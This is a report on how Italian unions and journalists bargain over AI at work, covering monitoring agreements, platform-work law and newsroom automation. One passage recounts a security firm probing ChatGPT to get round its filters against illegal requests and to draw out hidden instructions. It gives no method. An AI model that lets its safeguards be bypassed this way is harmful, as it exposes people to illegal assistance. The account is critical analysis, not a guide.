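The unions' main legal power comes from Article 4 of the Workers' Statute, which applies when an employer wants to install equipment that could monitor employees remotely. The employer must have an organisational, safety or security reason, and must first seek an agreement with union representatives. If they refuse, it can ask the labour inspectorate for permission. A union can therefore delay a system and set conditions, but cannot veto it. The article exempts tools that employees use to do their work, and lawyers disagree about when such a tool counts as a monitoring system. An employer that has collected data lawfully may also use them for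 discipline, as long as it has told employees how the monitoring works.

Article 4 binds only the employer, which is a problem when another company controls the system. *Governare l'IA nei luoghi di lavoro* (Peruzzi, 2025) cites 2024 guidance in which the inspectorate said it could not authorise monitoring if the data belonged to a third party, such as a contractor's client. The problem could also arise in deliveries. In November 2023 an association of Amazon's delivery contractors in Emilia-Romagna signed a protocol that provides for meetings about excessive workloads on particular routes. If Amazon's software plans the routes, the contractors can't change the calculation in response to what drivers tell them.

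Law 132 of 2025, Italy's law on AI, requires employers who use AI to tell their workers, and creates an observatory on AI and work at the labour ministry. It doesn't give unions a new right to bargain. An older rule also requires employers to explain automated systems to union representatives, but since 2023 it has covered only fully automated systems. An employer can therefore argue that a system is exempt because a manager approves each decision.

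The EU's 2024 directive on platform work goes further, but only for platforms such as food delivery and ride-hailing apps. They must explain their automated systems to workers' representatives and share their assessments of the risks to personal data. People must supervise the systems, and workers can ask for a review of important decisions. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must also pay the reasonable costs of an expert to help the representatives. This is especially useful because it helps the union understand an otherwise opaque system. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

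### What unions have obtained so far

Peruzzi, a labour lawyer at the University of Verona, studied company and local agreements signed mostly between 2023 and 2025. He selected those that mentioned technology or digitalisation, because searching only for "AI" would have missed many relevant ones. Just over a third of these mentioned AI explicitly. He cites agreements at more than forty companies, including food producers, banks and drug makers. Italy has no complete database of such agreements, so his selection is good evidence of what unions can obtain, but not of how often.

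The agreements most often cover training, followed by effects on jobs and by health and safety. Many require the company to inform or consult the union before it introduces new technology. This closes a gap in the general law on consultation, under which an employer may argue that new software is too small a change to require consultation. Other agreements set up committees with members from both sides. The bank Intesa Sanpaolo must notify a committee on digital transformation, AI and privacy before it uses a high-risk AI system on its staff. A local agreement in the province of Cuneo requires employers to say which data an AI system collects, why, and how long they will keep the data.

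The strongest clause on jobs is in the March 2025 agreement at CNP Vita Assicura, an insurer. It forbids the company to use AI in its processes if doing so would cause permanent employees to lose their jobs. The clause protects only employees who were already permanent when the parties signed, so the insurer could still use AI to avoid hiring others, much as Amazon plans to use robots.

Peruzzi found no agreement that obliges an employer to examine an algorithm's effects regularly with its workers, or to suspend it if the results are bad. The agreements hardly mention discrimination or profiling, and don't give workers a written explanation of automated decisions. He concludes that unions have bargained over surveillance and neglected the decisions that software makes or supports. Unions therefore have no real influence on a system's design, apart from some limits on what it may record and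 who may see the recordings.

This leaves out much of what workers complain about. Como (2026), in *L'Intelligenza Artificiale e l'organizzazione del lavoro nelle fabbriche digitali*, reports on six focus groups with about thirty delegates of Fiom, the CGIL's metalworkers' union, at six large factories that make aircraft parts, ships, microchips, steel tubes, household appliances and turbines. Como calls the result of AI, robots and digital monitoring "hyper-Taylorism", meaning work that managers have split into ever smaller tasks and sped up. Fiom commissioned the report and only its own delegates took part, so it can't show how common the problem is. But it suggests that the Alabama essay was wrong to treat the pace of work as a side issue, because that is mainly how these workers experience the algorithm.

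### One agreement, clause by clause

Peruzzi looked more closely at five sets of agreements under Article 4, where the clauses are most detailed. The agreements differ sharply on whether an employer can use the system's records against its staff.

| Company | What the system does | Use against employees |
|---|---|---|
| Saipem, 2024 | Cameras detect dangerous situations | Not its purpose, but the ordinary rules still apply |
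| Italiaonline, 2025 | Transcribes, summarises and analyses calls | Excluded, except for reporting unlawful conduct |
| Konecta, 2025 | Suggests actions to staff during calls | Excluded for discipline and evaluation |
| Blue Assistance, 2025 | Identifies callers, sorts requests and analyses calls | Excluded for discipline and evaluation |
| GSK and ViiV Healthcare, 2025 | Transcribes conversations and gives staff feedback | Possible after a compliance check |

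The GSK agreement, signed on 23 July 2025, covers a digital assistant for customer-facing employees of two linked drug companies. In the opening purpose clause, the company says the assistant is for organisational and productive purposes and to support human decisions, and disclaims any intention of monitoring employees remotely. That clause alone would be easy to evade, so the clauses on data matter more.

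A language model turns each recorded conversation into text and works out who said what. The system then removes names, telephone numbers and patients' details. It sends a summary and recommendations to the individual employee, who can use them for self-assessment. Marketing and sales managers receive only combined summaries, which they use to improve the company's promotional messages. Italiaonline's agreement allows a similar commercial use only if the combined data come from at least three people, which helps protect people in very small groups from being identified.

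The agreement forbids the system from inferring emotions from biometric data such as the voice. The EU's AI Act already bans this at work, with medical and safety exceptions, but writing the ban into the contract helps. Italiaonline's agreement allows an analysis of the "tone" of calls, and Peruzzi thinks this could break the ban if it covers employees' voices and not just the transcript. The national guidelines for the chemical industry, which includes GSK, had wrongly listed emotion recognition as high-risk rather than prohibited, which suggests that negotiators on both sides can sign things they don't fully understand.

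The agreement also sets out when the company may use the data to train machine-learning models and how long it may keep the data. This comes close to the Alabama essay's concern with workers' data, but the agreement doesn't give employees a share of any earnings from the improved model.

The disciplinary clause is the weakest part for employees. A group-level compliance team searches the transcripts for keywords. If it finds a conversation that may be inappropriate, a local compliance officer checks it and the company can start disciplinary proceedings. So the employer promises not to monitor staff but can still punish them for what the system picked up. Blue Assistance's staff have much better protection. In a rare case of a union's rights being built into the technology itself, a company representative and a union representative must each type in half of a password to listen to a recording.

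The GSK text simply states that the algorithms contain no bias that harms the employee's work. A test whose results the union could see would be more useful than this statement.

The most valuable clause limits the agreement to six months. A joint committee monitors the trial, and GSK needs a new agreement before it can adopt the assistant permanently. By the end of the trial, the union should know much more about the system than when it signed, and it can ask for changes. If the talks failed, GSK could still go to the labour inspectorate, but it would have to explain why a system it introduced by agreement should continue without one.

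### Who gets the savings

Peruzzi describes sharing AI's gains, through shorter hours or higher pay, as still unexplored in these agreements. Such sharing was the Alabama essay's central demand. Suppose an assistant reduces the average call from eight minutes to seven, so a week's calls that took each employee forty hours now take thirty-five. Without a clause on the subject, the employer decides whether to cut an eighth of the jobs, keep everyone on a 35-hour week at the same pay, or have them handle more calls.

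Italian unions can win shorter hours. In November 2023 the eyewear maker Luxottica agreed to a voluntary scheme that gives some factory workers about twenty days off a year, but it didn't present them as a share of what AI had saved. To claim such a share, a union must know how long the work took before and after the AI system was introduced, and usually only the employer has those records. Information clauses could give the union access to them, so it has good reason to ask for the data before the trial starts.

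### Committees or conflict

Some people in Italian labour relations would rather give workers a part in running the company than encourage them to fight it. The CISL, Italy's second-largest union confederation, promoted Law 76 of 2025, which takes this approach. The law provides for joint committees that propose improvements to products, processes and the organisation of work, and for at least ten hours of training a year for the workers' representatives. The CGIL criticised the law because it feared that participation would weaken bargaining.

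There is a good argument for applying the CISL's approach to AI. A supplier may change a model several times during a three-year contract, and a permanent committee can discuss each change as it comes. A company may also show a committee things it would hide from an opponent. Workers often know why a system fails before its engineers do. At Luxottica, experimental teams in each department suggest solutions to the union representatives, who use them in negotiations.

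Mezza hasn't answered this argument directly. He would probably say that a committee unable to hurt the company will receive reports and change nothing, which is the kind of "bureaucratism" he warned about. Peruzzi's findings partly support this, because the agreements create many committees but almost none can stop a system. But Mezza would have trouble rejecting participation altogether, because the continuous negotiation he wants has to happen somewhere between strikes.

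A German employer with a works council, the elected body that represents its employees, needs the council's consent before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If they can't agree, an arbitration board decides. Since 2021, a council that has to assess AI can also call in an expert at the employer's expense. Italian employees can get some of these rights by contract, as GSK's did for six months, but they have to win them company by company.

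## Journalists as negotiators of the AI used in newsrooms

Italian journalists start from a better position than most employees. Under their national contract, the editor-in-chief, not the publisher, organises the newsroom's work, and must first consult the newsroom committee, which represents the journalists. In *Il giornalista nell'età dello smart working*, a set of seminar papers for the journalists' union FNSI, Tartaglia, Fiengo and colleagues (2020) used these clauses to argue that publishers couldn't impose remote working on their own after the pandemic. The same argument could apply to software that changes who does what in a newsroom. But the editor only has to listen to the committee, which can't veto a decision.

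Mezza counts professions among his three negotiating parties. In one of the papers, he complained that journalists lost the contest over computing in the 1960s without noticing, letting engineers have what had begun as a science of information. He didn't want them to lose AI in the same way.

### The 2020 study

Much of his evidence comes from a study that Italy's Order of Journalists, the profession's official body, commissioned from the University of Naples Federico II. Enrica Amaturo directed it, and Mezza was its scientific coordinator. Amaturo, Mezza and colleagues (2020) describe its two phases in *I nuovi percorsi della notizia*. From October to December 2019 they searched online sources for the software that newsrooms used, mostly outside Italy. They also interviewed the editor of the news site Fanpage and a consultant at Echobox, an English company whose software schedules newspapers'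 posts on social media. From January to April 2020 they did more online research and, because of the pandemic, used an online form to question eleven other insiders.

The researchers found 35 tools. Some only tracked readers or trends, while others moderated comments or turned sports results and weather data into short reports. Italian newsrooms were more cautious than the American and British leaders. Eight of the eleven insiders said their organisation used automation, but only one reported automatic writing. Nine said their organisation automated the analysis of online trends, though only eight had reported any automation, so they probably didn't all understand "automation" in the same way.

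The researchers chose people for their positions and their willingness to take part, so eight out of eleven is weak evidence about Italian newsrooms in general. Most of the eleven were editors or managers, and none spoke for a newsroom committee. The Echobox consultant had a product to sell. Amaturo and colleagues questioned different people in the two phases, and the second began before Italy's lockdown, which weakens their description of the pandemic as an almost experimental chance to compare before and after. The study can't show what the pandemic changed, or whether automation eliminated jobs or made the news worse.

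Mezza's introduction to the study also contains a doubtful figure. He writes that news organisations directly manage 64% of the European market with automated tools. When he and Amaturo presented the study that November, the claim had become that 64% of European news outlets were replacing journalists' work with automatic devices, according to VareseNews' *Intelligenza artificiale “roba da giornalisti“, ma in Italia non è così* (2020). Neither claim is in the published analysis. Its nearest figure is that news organisations had developed 64.7% of the most autonomous tools themselves, which would fit 11 tools out of 17. For these tools, which mostly write text, journalists would have to bargain with their own publisher, not a technology company.

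### Arbitration by the algorithm

Mezza calls what happens in an automated newsroom "arbitration by the algorithm". Software records what readers open, when they open it and how long they stay. It uses these data to profile readers and compares their tastes with the newspaper's style. It then predicts which stories will hold which readers' attention, at what time and on which platform. Finally, it recommends when to post each story and how to word it, and the journalist follows the recommendation.

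Suppose an editor has one story about hospital waiting lists and another about a footballer's divorce. For an evening post, the software scores the hospital story at 40 and the divorce at 90. Nobody tells the editor to drop the hospital story, but if the publisher judges editors by clicks, the editor will post the divorce at eight in the evening and the hospital story when few people are looking. The hospital story's poor results are then added to the software's data, so the next story about hospitals gets an even lower score.

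Mezza says that journalists end up asking how to post a story and no longer ask why they should post it. In his view, they used to decide what mattered to the public but have now joined the people whose behavior algorithms calculate.

The study's interviews support a weaker version of this. Federico Sattanino, the Echobox consultant, said the software scored each article for likely traffic and scheduled its posting, while staff could still set the wording and keywords. Some newsrooms ran it only at night and at weekends. Mezza writes that all the main Italian papers now have a supplier of such "editorial intelligence", but the study's list of Echobox users includes only one Italian daily, *Il Sole 24 Ore*. Only four of the eleven insiders reported automated distribution, and some said the web hardly affected their choice of stories.

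Newsrooms can also use reader data to improve journalism without using it to choose subjects. Fanpage's staff added subtitles to its videos after finding that most followers watched them with the sound off. The editor said this increased the videos' reach by 40% to 60%.

Mezza also treats a newspaper's scheduling software and Facebook's ranking algorithm as if they were the same. A newspaper buys its scheduling software and can cancel it, but it has no contract through which to change how Facebook decides who sees its posts. The study includes the *Corriere di San Nicola*, a local paper near Caserta that got more than half its traffic from Facebook. The paper could bargain with a scheduling software company like Echobox, but it could hardly threaten to leave Facebook.

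### The architect and the engineer

Mezza proposes two new kinds of journalist. A "journalist-architect" would design systems to suit the paper's editorial aims, and bring in other skills when the news required them, such as epidemiology during the pandemic. A "journalist-engineer" would choose among the products on the market, bargain with suppliers and adapt what the paper bought. Managers close to the top of the company usually do this work now. Mezza wants employment contracts to recognise both roles as journalism, so that any software the paper buys becomes a joint product with the newsroom.

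Mezza doesn't say what the engineer should ask for. With scheduling software, the engineer might ask for a few prime slots each day for stories the editors consider important, whatever their score. The engineer could also ask why certain subjects score badly, and stop the supplier from using the paper's reader data for other customers.

There is some room for such demands. Sattanino said that talks with publishers took two to six months, and that prices ran from about €500 a month for a small paper to £15,000 for a very large one. A customer paying £180,000 a year can expect the supplier to change a few things, but a local paper paying €6,000 probably can't.

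The harder problem is whom the engineer represents. The publisher pays for the software and will usually want it to save money. If the software does this by replacing journalists, the publisher and the supplier are on the same side. The newspaper therefore has to negotiate with its supplier, and the journalists with their publisher. An engineer who is also a journalist could help the journalists by telling the newsroom committee what a system does and what it could do after an upgrade. That person would need protection from dismissal for doing so, which is a better reason to put the role in the contract than the prestige of a new title.

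In February 2026, according to VareseNews, Mezza proposed another role for journalists, which was to certify the language of "digital prostheses", meaning tools such as chatbots. He said that journalists no longer distribute the news because it now comes to people without their looking for it. His proposal follows from his belief that a model's vocabulary reflects its owner's view of the world.

Journalists are well suited to this, because they already argue about whether to call something an invasion or an operation, a reform or a cut. A newsroom could put the same fifty questions about a war to a chatbot in several languages, publish the differences between its answers and repeat the test after every update. But Mezza hasn't said what standard a chatbot would have to meet, or what would happen if it failed. A certifier also has to be independent of both sides, which a negotiator isn't.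 That independence would be awkward to maintain at newspapers whose publishers have deals with the companies that make the chatbots.

### What the probing of ChatGPT showed

In January 2023, five weeks after ChatGPT came out, Mezza thought he had found a practical example of negotiating the algorithm. In *Nei giornali ChatGPT tende a sostituire il lavoro vivo con lavoro morto* (2023), an article for the local news site VareseNews, he described how staff at Swascan, an Italian cybersecurity firm, had probed ChatGPT to find out which principles it followed and whether they could get round its filters against illegal requests. The firm's chief executive said they had reached the system's "soul" and separated good from evil.

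Mezza concluded that outsiders could change the system's "personality" and bring it closer to journalists' professional ethics. He thought this put the aim of negotiating the algorithm into practice. But the probing achieved much less than he thought, because observing what a model does, reading its rules and changing it are different things.

When Eliana Como, the researcher who also studied Fiom's factories, asked ChatGPT for books on AI in Italian publishing, it suggested five or six convincing titles. She looked for them, even in bookshops, but they didn't exist. Anyone can find mistakes like these by checking a chatbot's answers, and with enough questions they can learn how often it makes them, but not why.

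The rules a chatbot follows are hard to inspect. A company may give its chatbot written instructions that users don't see, and testers can sometimes get the chatbot to repeat them. But a chatbot that outputs titles of nonexistent books can also output nonexistent rules, so the rules it outputs are weak evidence unless the company confirms them. Much of its behaviour also comes from training, which leaves no list of principles inside the model. For this reason, Mezza's image of an "ethical molecule", which he thought Swascan had located, is misleading.

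Changing the model itself means altering its parameters, the numbers set during training, and Swascan had no access to them. Testers who get around a filter change only the answers in their own conversation, and the next user gets the same model as before.

Mezza missed this because he believed that ChatGPT learned from every question and had already become a different product after a month of use. In fact its parameters didn't change while people talked to it. It could use earlier messages in a conversation, and OpenAI could train a later version on saved conversations. He also thought it searched the web for its answers, which it couldn't do at the time. If he had been right about the learning, millions of users could have reshaped the model just by using it, and something like bargaining from below might have been possible, but OpenAI decided what went into the next version.

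No one negotiated either. OpenAI promised Swascan nothing and could close any gap the firm found. Such findings can still help in a negotiation, because a customer who can show that a filter fails has a good reason to demand a repair or a lower price.

Mezza's better idea, in the same article, is to compare a newsroom dealing with its AI supplier to a patient dealing with a doctor. Patients who know no medicine still insist on hearing their options and what each treatment will do to them. A newspaper can make similar demands of its supplier without examining how the model works internally.

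### Reprogramming a model in late 2026

Newsrooms now have better options than probing. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. An editor can check a chatbot's answers against this document and complain about a specific breach. A newspaper that builds a tool on an OpenAI model can also add its own instructions, such as never to write a quotation that isn't in the reporter's notes.

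But OpenAI writes the Model Spec, sets the limits on what customers may change and can revise both. In 2025 it asked about a thousand people how its models should behave and changed some passages of the Spec as a result. This was consultation rather than bargaining, because OpenAI decided which passages to change.

A newspaper has more freedom with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a modified version of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that avoided subjects censored in China. Perplexity's staff identified about 300 of these subjects, wrote training examples and retrained the model to answer questions about them. This is what Mezza means by reprogramming, and Perplexity didn't need DeepSeek's agreement to do it.

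A newspaper could retrain a model on its archive and published corrections to follow its house style and flag unsourced claims. It would need engineers, computing capacity and careful tests, and would have to repeat much of the work whenever it moved to a better model. A large publishing group could afford this, and perhaps a cooperative of the kind Mezza wants could too.

Even then, the newspaper would correct only the faults it noticed. Perplexity knew what to look for, because China's censorship is well known. The newspaper would find it much harder to discover that a model describes strikes mainly as a nuisance to commuters, especially if most of its own archive does the same.

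Retraining a model isn't a negotiation either, since the developer takes no part, but it helps a newspaper negotiate. A newspaper with a usable model of its own can turn down a bad contract from OpenAI, which gives it some of the leverage that Mezza requires of a negotiating party. The journalist-engineer therefore makes more sense now than in 2020, when a newspaper that rejected a supplier's system often had to do without one.

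### What Italian journalists have obtained

Publishers had not involved journalists much by the spring of 2025, according to *L'AI nel settore editoriale in Italia*, a study Como wrote for the Fondazione Di Vittorio, the research institute of the CGIL union. The study combines a review of earlier work with ten interviews, eight with delegates of the CGIL's communications union at large publishing groups and two with activists from associations of translators and dubbers. None of the ten spoke for the FNSI, so the study is better evidence about publishing staff in general than about journalists.

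The delegates described a lot of talk and a few experiments. A delegate at RCS, the publisher of *Corriere della Sera*, called this "digital washing". *La Repubblica* had tried automatic translation but suspended it because people could tell a machine had done it. The delegates had not yet seen AI replace staff in their companies, though they expected it to threaten jobs later. Como mentions a small case elsewhere, in which the German group Axel Springer closed the Milan office of its news service Upday, dismissed four people and later launched an AI news generator under the same name. AI has improved so much since these interviews that the publishers' caution may not have lasted.

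The study's most useful evidence on bargaining concerns two agreements with OpenAI. RCS made one in July 2024 for a service that answers readers' questions about the economy. The *Corriere* newsroom committee protested that the publisher had ignored Article 42 of the national contract, which, as Como reads it, obliges publishers to negotiate technological changes with the journalists' representatives. Later that year Gedi, the publisher of *La Repubblica*, made a secret agreement covering its journalists' work. The committee demanded payment for that work without knowing what the agreement contained.

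In the Gedi case, Italy's privacy authority warned that the publisher would lose control of the personal data in its archive once OpenAI had them, and that the people concerned would be unable to exercise their rights. The journalists had a contract that seemed to guarantee them a say, but the regulator, which was not a party to it, was the one that raised a serious obstacle. This counts against Mezza's view that organised groups should come first and law second. The case also shows how a journalist-engineer might have helped the committee, for example by asking whether OpenAI could train models on the articles and whether it had to delete them when the agreement ended.

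Journalists have had more success making rules for themselves. A new code of ethics, approved in December 2024, forbids using AI as a substitute for journalism. Journalists who use AI must say so and check the sources and the facts. The code gives them grounds to refuse an improper order, but it doesn't bind a publisher who wants to replace them or a supplier who wants their articles. In February 2025, unions signed a separate protocol on AI at the online publisher Italiaonline. Como gives it as an example of joint monitoring of how the systems develop.

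Dubbers got a stronger promise in their national contract of December 2023, which says that clients may not pass their work to companies that train AI. An activist from the dubbers' association wondered how anyone could enforce this once a film had been on television. The translators' activist had the same worry about books, and suggested that AI companies pay into a collective fund for authors' pensions and training. The fund is one of the few proposals from the publishing unions and associations that would work even if nobody could trace which book or article a model was trained on.

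The FNSI went on strike on 28 November 2025 for a new national contract to replace the one that had expired in 2016, and its demands included rules on AI. The union was by then led by Alessandra Costante, who in 2020 had told the FNSI seminar that the existing contract already contained the "antibodies" against publishers who wanted to break up newsrooms. If a strike keeps *Corriere della Sera* from appearing for a day, its publisher, RCS, loses sales and advertising, while OpenAI loses almost nothing. Because RCS also signs the agreement with OpenAI, journalists can try to make it demand terms that they couldn't get from OpenAI themselves.
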